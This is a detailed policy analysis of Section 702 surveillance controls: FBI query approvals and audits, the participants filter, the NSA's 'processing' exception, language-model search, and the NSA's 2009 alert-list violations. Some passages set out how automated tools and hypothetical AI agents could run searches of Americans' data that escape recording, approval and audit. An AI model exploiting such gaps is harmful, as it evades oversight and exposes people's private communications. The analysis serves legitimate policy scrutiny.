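An AI can confirm a court order only if the law requires someone to obtain one. If an FBI agent asked it today to search for the Ohio cousin's messages to gather intelligence about the broker, it would have to accept the yearly certification or refuse a search that the statute allows. To avoid this, Congress would have to require an order for such searches or tell the AI to check something else, such as the lawyer's approval and the facts behind it.

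An AI applying a rule like the 2018 one could at least ask for the order's docket number and check it against the court's records before opening any messages. It could also have questioned a user who answered "No" and then typed that the search was for a bribery case. But it would still have had to decide whether a search with a weak foreign connection was really a search for foreign intelligence, a question on which the FBI disagreed with the Justice Department's auditors.

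## FBI controls since 2019 and what each achieved

FBI staff need no court order to search Section 702 data for an American's information for foreign intelligence purposes, but since April 2024 they have normally needed a lawyer's approval. This requirement is one of about a dozen controls the FBI has added since late 2019. The FBI now runs far fewer searches for Americans' information than in 2021, and auditors fault a much smaller share of those searches. The controls arrived so close together that it is hard to tell which ones caused these improvements, and DOJ OIG did not try to measure the effect of each one.

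### One query from start to finish

Suppose an agent wants to search the hackers' messages for the Texas hospital company's internet domain. The company is a U.S. person, so the agent goes through roughly these steps:

1. The agent fills in a form with the search term, the reasons and any limits, such as a range of dates, and sends it to the field office's chief lawyer or that lawyer's deputy. An approval lasts up to 180 days.
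2. In the search system, the agent opts to include FISA data. Otherwise the system leaves Section 702 data out.
3. The agent states the purpose of the search and labels the domain as a U.S. person term.
4. The agent says whether the term belongs to a sensitive category, such as politicians or journalists.
5. The agent types the specific facts that make the search likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.
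6. The agent types the approving lawyer's name and the date of approval, and the system runs the search.
7. The agent uploads the approval form to the FBI's case management system.
8. The FBI's internal auditors and the National Security Division each review the search, normally starting the following week.

An agent can skip the approval if they reasonably believe that the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. Other searches need more than the usual approval. The FBI's Deputy Director must approve a search for an American politician, political appointee, political organization, news outlet or journalist. A lawyer must approve a search for a religious organization or a prominent member of one. A lawyer must also approve every batch query, even if all the terms belong to foreigners.

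### Whether the system verifies the approval

The search system appears to record the approval without verifying it. According to DOJ OIG, the software requires a name and a date, but the approval form is not part of the system. An agent who typed the name of a lawyer who had never seen the request would apparently still get the results. Witnesses wanted the FBI to build the form into the system, but DOJ OIG says the software is too old for that to be feasible. The FBI's auditors check afterwards whether the person named had the authority to approve the search and whether the terms match the form.

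From 20 April 2024 to 20 April 2025, the National Security Division found fault with 127 of about 9,089 U.S. person queries:

| Fault | Queries |
|---|---|
| No valid approval from a lawyer | 49 |
| Misspelt search term | 37 |
| Too few facts to expect foreign intelligence | 18 |
| Approved limits left out, or a broader term than the lawyer had approved | 13 |
| A lawyer's approval but not the Deputy Director's | 7 |
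| Emergency search with inadequate written reasons | 3 |

Twenty-three of the 49 queries without valid approval took place in the first two months. The FBI took several months to add the boxes for the approver's name and date, so some of the people who ran these queries may never have seen them.

The seven queries without the Deputy Director's approval all came from one employee. The employee had correctly written on the form that they concerned the media, but the lawyer who approved them did not remind the employee that the Deputy Director also had to approve them. The employee then failed to mark the queries as sensitive in the search system, which relies on the user to do so.

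Software that compared each search with an electronic copy of the approved form could have stopped up to 106 of the 127 searches, because it could have detected a missing approval, a misspelt term or a forgotten date limit. It would not have stopped the 18 searches that had too few facts to support them. A lawyer had apparently approved those, since DOJ OIG counts the unapproved ones separately.

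### The controls and their start dates

The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote the other main evaluation. In this table, "Both" means that the Board's staff and DOJ OIG reached similar conclusions.

| Control | Kind | Start | Judgment of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and reasons for U.S. person queries | Software | November 2019 | Serious violations continued (DOJ OIG) |
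| Opting in to Section 702 data | Software | June and August 2021 | Ended most accidental searches (DOJ OIG) |
| Reasons in the user's own words | Software | Autumn 2021 | Probably fewer unjustified searches (both) |
| Block on crime-only searches | Software | 2024 | No improper ones reported since the ban (both) |
| Approval of batch queries | Lawyer | June 2021 for 100 or more terms, September 2023 for all | Very few violations since (both) |
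| Approval of sensitive queries | Lawyer or Deputy Director | March 2022 | Probably fewer violations (DOJ OIG) |
| Approval of all U.S. person queries | Lawyer | April 2024 | Helped (both) |
| Yearly training | Training | 2022 | Better understanding of the query standard (DOJ OIG) |
| Penalties for violations | Discipline | June 2023 | Probably better compliance, but perhaps fewer proper searches (both) |
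| Compliance as part of field office leaders' appraisals | Discipline | October 2023 | Unclear (DOJ OIG) |
| Audit of every U.S. person query | Audit | April 2024 | Helped (both) |

### Changes to the software

Under the opt-in setting, staff who do not choose Section 702 data can no longer search it by accident. The setting's effect on the number of queries is less certain. The Board's staff count 3,171,012 U.S. person queries in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second, a fall of 93%. The FISA court compared two three-month periods in that year and thought the new setting was the only apparent explanation for the fall. But the Board's staff identify two other causes. The Russian cyber batches had inflated the earlier total, and in June the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches.

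In autumn 2021 the FBI replaced its menu of preset reasons for a search with a blank text box. At first, staff filled in the box after searching but before reading any messages. Some found ways to open the messages without giving a reason, so in September 2023 the FBI required staff to write the reason before searching. That month it also removed FISA data from a second system, which searched many databases at once and had produced many of the accidental searches.

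The share of reviewed queries that failed the query standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after RISAA. DOJ OIG thinks the blank box contributed, because it makes staff think about the standard and gives auditors something to check. But training and approval rules also changed during those years.

Two audits by the FBI's own staff give a closer before-and-after comparison. The first found that 82% of 2,159 sampled queries from the year to March 2021 met the standard. The second found that 96% of 558 sampled queries from July 2021 to March 2022 did. The second audit was meant to test the opt-in setting, batch approval and new training together, so it can't separate their effects. Both samples also included searches of data collected under individual orders.

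### Approval by lawyers and the Deputy Director

The evidence for batch approval is unusually clear. The National Security Division found tens of thousands of improper queries in batches run from 2019 to 2021. It reviews every batch, and DOJ OIG reports only two queries that failed the standard since September 2023, when a lawyer's approval became compulsory for all batches. Staff also ran only five batches from March to May 2025, down from 51 in the same months of 2022. However, queries within batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. The FBI explained the increase to the Board's staff by saying that users might have become more familiar with the rules, and that it had more evidence to find for criminal defendants.

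Sensitive queries rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI had not formally studied the reasons, but suggested "significant operational need" and greater familiarity with the rules. The Board's staff do not say how many of these queries concerned politicians, journalists or religious figures. DOJ OIG's figure for the year to April 2025 is 1,075, but it can include repeated queries.

DOJ OIG found no sensitive query in that year that failed the query standard. Paul Abbate, the Deputy Director for most of the period, said he had refused several requests because of how they would look or because the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. The FBI keeps no record of requests that the Deputy Director does not approve. DOJ OIG recommended that it start, and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that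 this would take extra resources without giving Americans more privacy. Without such records, auditors can't tell how often the Deputy Director's review stops a search, or whether successive deputies apply the same standard.

### Training and discipline

In November 2021, the National Security Division issued guidance with examples of proper and improper queries. Since 2022, everyone with access to Section 702 data has had to complete three online training modules a year, and the FBI later added a test to each. DOJ OIG believes that training improved staff's understanding of the standard, but it could not isolate the training's effect.

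The FBI introduced escalating penalties in June 2023. After one negligent violation, employees lose access to FISA data until they have retrained. After a second within two years, a lawyer must approve all their queries for at least two weeks. After a third, they can lose access permanently. The FBI refers suspected deliberate or reckless violations to its Inspection Division. In July 2024 it extended the penalties to people who approve improper queries.

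By November 2024 the FBI had decided more than 800 cases. It found negligence in six and referred one employee to the Inspection Division for searches about members of the media. One of the negligent employees had labelled an American as a non-U.S. person to avoid writing a reason.

Judging by these numbers, the FBI rarely punishes honest mistakes, but an investigation can be unpleasant even for someone it clears. Some cases took months, and staff talked of "FISA jail". DOJ OIG says the FBI does not always suspend access during an investigation and may waive suspension for errors such as typos. However, a government fact sheet, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), says anyone involved in a violation immediately loses access to raw FISA data pending review. If that is now the practice, a misspelt name could keep an analyst from the data for some time.

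### U.S. person queries by year

The official totals run from December to November:

| Year | U.S. person queries | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The two half-year figures for 2021 add up to 3,394,053, more than the table's total, because they use an older method that counted repeated searches. The official totals now count each search term once, however many times staff run it. The National Security Division's reviews still include repeats, which is why it could review about 9,089 queries in the year to April 2025.

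The FBI reported the 2025 rise to Congress in a March 2026 letter. The letter gave no reason for it, and the FBI declined to comment, according to The Record. ODNI (2026) describes the rise as slight and says the number stayed low largely because of technical and policy controls and "individual caution". The fact sheet counts 3,934 of the 2025 queries as searches for subjects and 786 as searches for victims.

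According to the letter, as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), 38% of queries returned any Section 702 data in 2024 and 28% did in 2025. That is about 2,100 queries in each year, although the FBI ran almost 1,900 more queries in 2025.

### What the compliance rates cover

Several compliance rates are in circulation, and all of them rest on the National Security Division's reviews:

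| Rate | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | April to November 2024 | U.S. person queries that followed all the query rules | Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
| 98.6% | April 2024 to April 2025 | The same, from 127 faults in about 9,089 queries | DOJ OIG |
| 99.3% | April 2024 to April 2025 | U.S. person queries that met the query standard | DOJ OIG |
| 98.9% | Not stated | Compliance of reviewed U.S. person queries | *Section 702 by the Numbers* |

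The 98.9% figure is the newest, but it isn't good evidence of further improvement because it comes without the period covered or the number of queries. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable because, before RISAA, the division reviewed samples, usually from 20 to 30 field offices, and one person could distort the result. From December 2023 to May 2024 the violation rate was 5.29%, but the Board's staff say it would have been 1.61% without one analyst's errors.

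All four rates cover only queries that the FBI labelled as U.S. person queries. They leave out U.S. person queries that staff mislabelled and searches that the system did not record as queries. To look for wrong labels, the division examined 10,667 queries that staff in 18 field offices and one headquarters division had marked as not involving a U.S. person. It found that 64 of them (0.6%) did, and 57 of those had no lawyer's approval. The true rate may well be lower, because one employee with outdated guidance made more than half of the labelling errors that the division found in its samples that year.

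The number of improper searches also depends on how many searches the FBI runs. If 1.5% of the 7,413 searches in 2025 broke the rules, about 111 were improper. At the same rate, a million searches would produce 15,000 improper ones. The FBI ran nearly three million in 2021, and an AI system that started searches on its own could reach such numbers again. At that volume, a warrant-checking AI would need a much lower error rate than today's staff to keep improper searches as low as they are now.

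### Why the number of queries fell

Better compliance explains much of the fall in searches in 2021 and 2022, when the FBI ended most accidental searches and put controls on large batches. It can't explain much of the 90% fall in 2024. Judging by the samples, only about 3% of searches failed the standard in 2022. If staff had stopped running only those, the total would have fallen by about 3%. Even if the true share was several times higher, most of the searches that staff stopped running would probably have met the standard.

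Some of the searches counted as U.S. person searches may not have concerned Americans. In 2022 and 2023, most labelling errors involved terms that staff had wrongly marked as U.S. person terms, which inflated the totals. Once searches with that label needed a lawyer's approval, staff had a good reason to stop using it just to be safe.

Many officials think that staff are avoiding legitimate searches. Witnesses told DOJ OIG that colleagues were put off by the paperwork, repeated questions from auditors and fear of discipline, especially as many searches find nothing. But this evidence is second-hand, because none of the witnesses who run queries said that they were reluctant themselves. One field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 query since June 2023, including queries about foreigners. Witnesses there said that agents and analysts appreciated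 the "top cover".

The officials worry most that the FBI will miss a threat. The Board's staff take this concern seriously, as does *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a Volokh Conspiracy blog post that supports renewing the law. DOJ OIG gives no example of a threat that the FBI missed because someone avoided a search.

A search can be lawful without being useful. FBI staff ran more queries in 2025 than in 2024, but the number that returned data did not increase overall. This suggests that staff had not been missing much in 2024, but the evidence is weak because a search that finds nothing can still rule out a suspicion, and a single result can matter a great deal. The FBI, the National Security Division and DOJ OIG have not systematically studied what caused the earlier fall in searches. The audits can't settle the question because they cover only the searches that staff ran. Auditors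 would also need to sample investigations in which nobody searched for an American, and assess whether a search would have been justified and what it would have found.

Some of the decline may also reflect FBI personnel reading through Section 702 data by hand when they could run a query. The Justice Department told the Board's staff of anecdotal evidence that some do this. Reading by hand is slower, and it can expose an American's messages to an analyst without adding to the number of queries.

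## What counts as a query: filter tools, automated processing and language models

The written reasons, approvals and audits that the FBI has introduced since 2019 apply only to queries, not to other ways of reaching an American's messages, such as reading through a target's mail by hand. For about ten years, staff could use a menu in one of the FBI's main systems to pull up a particular American's messages, and nobody counted this as a query. A warrant-checking AI would have the same gap, because it would run its check only for acts that legally required one.

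### The FBI's participants filter

A *filter tool* is software that narrows data already retrieved, for example to messages involving a chosen person. The FBI's version, the "participants filter", had been in one of its main systems for storing FISA data since 2014, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Staff used it while reviewing the results of an earlier query. They picked an FBI case number or a target's account from a menu, or typed it into a search bar, and the system listed the "participants" who had been in contact with the target. Staff could then select a participant and read that person's messages. The menu also showed how many times each participant appeared in the results.

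Suppose an agent investigating the arms broker runs a proper query for the broker's email address. The filter lists the broker's correspondents, including the cousin in Ohio, with the number 14 next to the cousin's address. The agent selects the cousin and sees the 14 messages. To search for the same address on the ordinary search screen, the agent would have had to write down specific facts and, since April 2024, get approval first, but the filter required neither.

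Justice Department auditors noticed the filter during a field office review in August 2024, four months after RISAA became law. In September the FISA court ordered the government to report whether using the filter amounted to a query. The National Security Division answered on 7 February 2025 that it did. Selecting a participant ran a new query of the raw data, with the participant's account as the query term, rather than just sorting the results already on the screen.

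The FBI had treated the selection as part of the original query, so the filter did not prompt users for a reason or an approval, and the system did not record each use. The division told the court that it had no access to historical data that would show whether these queries had followed the rules.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court dealt with the filter in about a page of its ruling of 18 March 2025 and ordered nothing further about it. By then the FBI had switched the filter off on the division's instructions. It had also promised to notify the court and explain how it would comply with the query rules if it ever switched the filter back on. The court approved the year's certifications.

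Later in 2025 the FBI redesigned and restored the filter. Each use now brings up the standard query prompts and leaves a record, according to a DOJ OIG passage that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes.

### Two accounts of the harm

The Board's staff think the risk to privacy was probably "minimal". Except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the first query had already retrieved, so users could have read them anyway. The Justice Department estimated that if the first query was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter queries would have met the query standard too. The department accepted that users might have run improper searches with the filter, including searches for politicians or for evidence of ordinary crimes, but found no indication that anyone had.

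The Brennan Center's briefing paper *FISA Section 702* (2026) describes the same events as the FBI's "evasion" of RISAA. It points out that nobody counted or audited the searches for Americans that staff ran through the filter. The reported fall in such searches in 2024 is therefore based on incomplete data, and the true number is probably unknowable. For the same reason, the paper argues against taking the reported improvement in compliance at face value.

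"Evasion" suggests intent, which is unlikely because the filter is four years older than the statutory definition of a query. Its designers can't have built it to get around RISAA, and they may not have thought of it as a search at all. Still, it is remarkable that the FBI spent several years rebuilding its controls on searches for Americans without noticing that this menu bypassed them.

The staff's point about overlap is valid but limited. An agent who may read the broker's mail could find the cousin's 14 messages by scrolling. But the query rules also limit whom the government singles out, and the filter made it very easy to pick one American from a list. A good reason to search for the broker is not necessarily a reason to expect foreign intelligence in the cousin's messages, which might be entirely about a wedding. The first query may also have needed no approval, because the broker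 is a foreigner. The Board's staff acknowledge that where the participant was a U.S. person, the additional requirements had probably not been met.

The lack of evidence of misuse is not very reassuring, because the system kept no record of the searches where misuse would have appeared.

The Brennan Center is right that the 2024 total is incomplete. But the filter was in use long before 2024, so earlier totals probably left out searches made with it too. The omission could explain part of the drop in 2024 only if staff used the filter more as ordinary searches became harder. They had a reason to do so, but there are no records of whether they did.

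### Press reports of the March 2026 ruling

A year later, the court reportedly found similar tools at several agencies. Its opinion of 17 March 2026 is still classified, so the public knows about this part only from news reports based on anonymous sources.

The New York Times, as quoted in The American Prospect (2026), reported that the judge "objected to tools" that agencies with access to raw data had created to help analysts "process messages". The agencies must re-engineer the tools. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the judge's concerns covered the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. The Brennan Center, summarising reports in the Times and the Washington Post, also names the CIA. It says that the FBI's tool is separate from the 2024 filter and that the FBI used it "seemingly with DOJ's blessing".

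The Brennan Center concludes that violations of RISAA are continuing and that all three agencies' query counts for 2025 are incomplete. This may be correct, but it depends on details that the reports leave out. The judge may have held that each use of these tools is a query, or may have objected to something narrower, such as how the tools display results. The conclusion about RISAA also applies better to the FBI than to the NSA or the CIA, because the act's approval and audit rules cover only FBI queries. The NSA and the CIA must still record every U.S. person query term, so their counts would be incomplete if the tools ran unrecorded searches for Americans.

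The Board's staff published their mild assessment about two weeks after this ruling, but it covers only the participants filter and procedures that the court approved in 2025, so it can't show whether the newer tools are equally harmless.

### The NSA's exception for "processing"

In 2023 the NSA rewrote its procedures so that "processing" raw Section 702 data does not count as a query. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labelling and indexing as examples of processing, and explains that analysts often can't run a query until a machine has processed the data.

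The definition is broader than those examples. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, sets out the wording. Processing covers any step needed to make raw data intelligible, and any "machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" it. There are two limits. An action is not processing if:

1. it presents information for a human to inspect; or
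2. without human inspection, it produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention.

The FISA court approved the change in April 2023. It reasoned that retrieval is an essential part of any query, and that Americans' privacy is at stake when someone reveals or uses their information, not when a machine only sorts it. The court did not think it mattered whether a person or an algorithm inspected the data.

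The court's example was an algorithm that adds an American to the no-fly list without any human involvement. Under the first limit alone, the NSA could have called this processing, because the algorithm showed nothing to a human. The second limit rules that out because the algorithm used the information to stop someone from flying, so the query rules can apply.

The court also considered a classified NSA system that automatically creates smaller datasets from a larger pool of raw data. It decided that the system does not run queries, because analysts still have to submit a query before they can see anything in the smaller datasets. Those datasets were also less likely than the original pool to contain Americans' information. The court considered automated processing much less intrusive on privacy than human reading, and thought it may sometimes protect privacy.

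The statute has no exception for processing, and the *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* note warns that the NSA's exception could allow intelligence analysis outside the limits that Congress set. The court was satisfied because the ordinary rules still apply to any automated action that reveals information or puts it to use. Much therefore depends on what counts as "affirmative use." The no-fly list is an easy case. It is harder to say whether a system makes affirmative use of an American's messages when it assigns that person a risk score that no one has yet looked at.

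### The CIA's tool

Judge Anthony Trenga approved the next year's certifications on 4 April 2024, according to a Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse case summary (Blakeway-Phillips, 2025). His ruling dealt with a classified CIA system that automatically mines and processes Section 702 data as it arrives. To use the processed data, an analyst must opt in when submitting a query, and the system returns only information related to the query's terms.

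The CIA's procedures have no exception for processing, but the court applied its 2023 reasoning. The system retrieves nothing until an analyst submits a query that follows the rules, so its earlier processing needs no separate justification. The court again found that the intelligence benefits outweighed a small intrusion on privacy.

Heavy redactions in the published opinion hide how the system works. The *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* note argues that it probably resembles a modern search engine that uses a language model. The model converts each message into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the user's question in the same way, and the search engine retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest. A search for "shipping weapons" can find a message about "moving the tools", which a search for matching words would miss. The comparison is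 plausible, but it is an inference from the unredacted text.

### Two automated systems that caused trouble

The court's March 2025 ruling describes two cases in which automation did more than prepare data for a human.

One of the FBI's automatic alerts marked stored messages as empty, although some contained information, for instance in the header. The FBI generally has to delete raw data that nobody has reviewed within five years of the certification's expiry. Its deletion software could treat any marked message as one that staff had reviewed, and so keep it for longer. The FBI turned this alert off in October 2024, but can't tell which marks came from software and which from people. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the harm was probably small, because messages marked as empty had little in them. The same mistake would matter more with an AI system that labelled every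 message, since one label could keep an American's message in the database and make it look as if a person had read it.

In the second case, an NSA system could automatically search Section 702 data for identifiers, such as account names, that the agency was already using for surveillance under Executive Order 12333. That order governs most foreign surveillance outside FISA, and it defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. Nobody had confirmed that the searches met the query standard. When the court told the government to consider suspending them, the government replied that doing so would "significantly degrade" the NSA's intelligence.

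The government later argued that the searches were proper as a group because internal policies already restricted surveillance under the order to information that FISA would also count as foreign intelligence. The court did not think the evidence fully supported this. It ordered the government to explain how the policies satisfied all three parts of the query standard, and whether any of the identifiers could belong to Americans. So the court did not exempt the searches for being automated, and it was reluctant to accept one general justification for all of them.

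The same ruling requires the government to report promptly if the NSA changes its rule that a human analyst must review Section 702 information before the agency shares it. The government must also report any case in which the NSA breaks the rule.

### Language models and the moment of observation

It is not publicly known whether agencies run language models on raw Section 702 data. According to the Texas Law Review note, they have probably used AI-based tools for several years. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, has contracts with AI companies, some of whose models are cleared to handle classified information. Congress has not addressed the use of AI in Section 702 surveillance, and any analysis by the FISA court remains classified, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* lists questions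 for Congress to put to officials, including whether the court has received a full description of every AI system in the programme.

A contract that requires compliance with FISA does not extend the query rules to acts that FISA doesn't treat as queries. For example, Just Security quotes OpenAI's March 2026 agreement with the Defense Department, which requires any handling of private information for intelligence to comply with FISA, among other laws.

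The note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a test for when legal scrutiny should begin. It builds on law professor Orin Kerr's argument that a digital search invades privacy when it exposes information to human observation. Kerr excludes AI searches because it is so hard to know how the systems reach their results. The note extends his argument to them by replacing human observation with *observability*. Under this test, scrutiny should begin when information leaves the system, either because someone can read the output or because the system does something with visible effects, such as adding a name to the no-fly list. Nobody needs to understand what happens inside the system to apply the test. An act that meets it is open to legal scrutiny but is not unlawful for that reason alone.

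The test fits the 2023 and 2024 rulings. An engineer could also apply much of it, because it is easier to identify where information leaves a system than to identify the system's reasoning.

The note also predicts that the query rules will keep AI from running searches by itself, because someone has to state specific facts before each search and current AI probably could not do this without first looking at the protected data. This seems to underestimate what AI can do. An AI agent with the FBI's file on the Texas hospital company could describe the break-in and explain why the hackers' messages were likely to mention the company before opening any of them. The law might still not accept an explanation from a machine, as the FBI's procedures assume that a human runs the query.

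Just Security raises a problem that the observability test does not solve. A language model matches on meaning, so a user who asks who is organising a protest can get the name of an American whose messages never include the word "protest". Nobody has typed the American's name, so there may be no record of a search for that person. The answer is observable, so it would warrant scrutiny under the test. But the test would not trigger the stricter rules for Americans, because those depend on what the user entered, not the output.

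Intelligence reports normally replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1". An analyst who wants the name must request it, and the agency records the decision. Just Security points out that a language model might work out the identity from the surrounding details, without a request or an obvious record.

### Four test cases

The cases below apply the published definitions to an analyst who uses an AI system on raw Section 702 data. They assume the NSA's exception for processing applies. The answers are inferences because no published ruling deals directly with a language model of this kind.

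| Task | Query? | U.S. person query? | Does information become observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing all messages | No | No | No |
| Summarising one target's mailbox | Yes, when the system retrieves the mailbox | Not at first, but a follow-up question may be | Yes |
| Asking "who is organising this protest?" | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| Letting an agent write its own search terms | Yes, for each search | Yes, if a term identifies an American | Only for what the agent reports or acts on |

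**Indexing all messages.** The system reads every message, including the cousin's, and sorts them by meaning. This is processing, because nobody sees the result and the system does nothing with it, so a warrant-checking AI would run no check. That is sensible for a plain index, which must exist before anyone can search properly. But the definition of processing also covers labels. If the system labeled the cousin's messages "possible arms dealing" while building the index, it would have assessed an American for intelligence purposes without a query. If the label also delayed the deletion of the messages, as the FBI's marks could, the system would arguably have made affirmative use of it. The law would need to settle which kinds of label are only filing and which are judgments about a person.

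An analyst asks a language model to summarise the arms broker's email from the past year. Retrieving the mail with the broker's address is an ordinary query about a foreigner. The summary mentions that a cousin in Ohio keeps asking about money, and the analyst types, "What else does the cousin say?" This question does the same job as the participants filter. If the system searches the raw data again for the cousin's address, it runs a U.S. person query by the National Security Division's reasoning. If the whole mailbox is still in its working memory, it can answer without retrieving anything, and the question looks more like sorting earlier results. The analyst would see the same screen and learn the same facts either way. The cousin's legal protection should not depend on how much text a model can hold at once, but it might if a query is defined by retrieval.

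If an analyst asks "who is organising this protest?" and the system searches everyone's messages and returns a name, the search fits the definition of a query. The system uses the words of the question to retrieve messages, even though it compares meanings and not words. The search is not processing, because it presents information to a human. The query standard therefore applies, and the analyst could not meet it for an ordinary protest in an American city.

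A question that describes a person without naming them may not count as a U.S. person query. One could argue that a description which fits only one person identifies that person, just as adding a licence plate number to "Ford Crown Victoria" makes it a U.S. person query, especially since the purpose of the question is to identify someone. But an FBI agent who read the rule in the usual way would probably mark the question as not involving an American. It would then need no approval, and auditors would see it only if it fell into one of their samples. An AI that checked only the words of a request would make the same mistake. It would also need to check the answer, and withhold it if it named an American whom the request had not.

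An analyst asks an AI agent that writes its own search terms to find out how the broker moves parts through Ohio. The agent comes across the cousin's name in the broker's mail and searches for it, then for the cousin's business partner, then for the partner's bank. The analyst has not typed an American's name, but the agent has used names to retrieve raw data. The court's approach to automatic searches at the NSA suggests that each of these searches is a query and needs its own justification.

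The agency might reply that the searches were only intermediate steps, since the analyst saw just the final report. The best answer is the second limit on processing, because the agent makes affirmative use of the cousin's messages for intelligence analysis when it uses them to decide what to search for next.

The observability test gives less protection here. If the agent searches for 500 Americans and mentions one in its report, the results for the other 499 may never leave the system. Under the test, those 499 searches could then count as harmless. If a person had run them, each would count as a query under the FBI's rules, even if nobody opened the results. There is some justification for treating machines differently, because no official has learned anything about the 499. But doing so would also leave nobody responsible for deciding whom the agent may investigate, and the auditors would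 have no list of names to review.

Approval in advance is also awkward, because a lawyer can't approve search terms that the agent hasn't generated yet. The agent would have to stop before each search for an American, submit its reasons and wait for an answer. A warrant-checking AI could do this if the check covered the search terms it generates as well as the analyst's original request.

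## Earlier checks made by software and by phone companies

In February 2009 the NSA installed software that blocked any search unless the search term already had approval. The agency needed it because its systems had been violating the FISA court's orders every day for more than two and a half years. Phone companies had long had a similar job, confirming authorization rather than leaving that to the investigator. Under federal wiretap law, they could help the government listen in if they first received a court order or a written assurance that none was necessary.

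### The phone-records programme and its alert list

From May 2006, the FISA court ordered certain phone companies to give the NSA their call records in bulk daily. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Almost all of them concerned people the FBI was not investigating. The court therefore allowed the NSA to search the records only by starting from a number under "reasonable, articulable suspicion", meaning that specific facts tied it to a terrorist group covered by the orders. NSA officials decided whether a number met this standard. For American numbers, the agency's lawyers also had to confirm that the suspicion did not rest solely on activities such as political speech.

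An approved number was called a *seed*. A search could return the seed's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 75 new contacts, the third step alone would reach 75 × 75 × 75, or about 420,000 numbers, so one badly chosen seed could expose many people.

The NSA also had an *alert list* of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared the list with incoming records each day and notified analysts of matches. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11%) had approval, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) of 2 March.

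Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem on 9 January 2009, at an NSA briefing on the programme. They emailed the agency that day to check that they had understood, and notified the court on 15 January. According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), the NSA then tried and failed to repair the software, at one point loading the wrong list. It shut the whole process down on 24 January.

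Since August 2006 the NSA had been telling the court that all the foreign numbers on the list met the standard, and that the American ones were in direct contact with such a number or had been approved by the court. The NSA lawyer who drafted the first of these reports had asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it.

The NSA said some of its staff thought the court's limits covered only "archived" data, meaning records already stored in its analytical databases, not incoming ones. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when to archive the records, so this reading would also have let it decide when the rule applied. The agency also said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. That is easier to believe, because a month after the first discovery the NSA found a second automated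 tool that had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since 2006.

The government argued that the harm was limited. A match with an unapproved number did not trigger a search of that number's contacts, and the NSA found no intelligence report that resulted from searching an unapproved number. But analysts still learned that a number they had no approval to search appeared in the records.

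### From a warning to a block

The NSA had already tried a weaker control. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without realising which database they were in. The agency retrained them and changed the search tool so that analysts had to turn on access to the phone records and acknowledge doing so. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched with five unapproved numbers. Two others used 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the new version in place. Like the FBI's later question about court orders, the tool required an acknowledgement but did not check it against any record of approval.

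The Emphatic Access Restriction, installed on 20 February 2009, shut all automated tools out of the phone records and rejected an analyst's search unless the NSA had marked the number as approved. This narrow check required no judgment from the software. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009) includes a sworn statement in which the NSA's director likened the restriction to a firewall.

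The software could not check whether a number had been properly marked as approved. NSA (2009), the agency's examination of its own programme, found that between May 2006 and February 2009 it had marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the required legal review. The software would have accepted all of them, but the agency happened to correct the marks shortly before installing it.

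Analysts had treated all of a person's known numbers as approved once any one of them was, but the software block required a separate approval for each number. The block did not cover one database of call details, which lay outside the system it protected. The NSA planned to move that database's functions into the system, and the agency's sample audits found no improper searches of the database.

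Walton did not accept the new software as sufficient. The previous fix had failed, and in a separate matter the NSA had just learned that a filter meant to prevent excess collection had not worked since its site opened the previous July. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would not treat "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as proof that the agency had solved the problem, and it required a sworn statement that the NSA had tested any such remedy successfully. Until September 2009 the government also had to ask the court's permission before searching with each number, unless there was an imminent threat to life.

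### What happened after the block

The NSA's audits from March to June 2009 found no further improper searches. Over the next four years, the government reported ten types of violation to the court, most of them isolated. In one case, an analyst searched with a number whose approval had expired earlier that month, and the NSA changed its software to prevent a repeat. In another, officials had approved a number based on information that later proved wrong, so checking for an approval mark could not have caught the error.

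A change that the court approved in 2012 weakened the block more. The NSA began to run periodic automatic searches on every approved number and copy the results into a separate "corporate store". Analysts could then search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, using numbers that nobody had approved. With about 300 approved numbers a year and 75 contacts per number, the store would have contained records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. The block still protected the main database, but analysts could look up many of the same people in the store.

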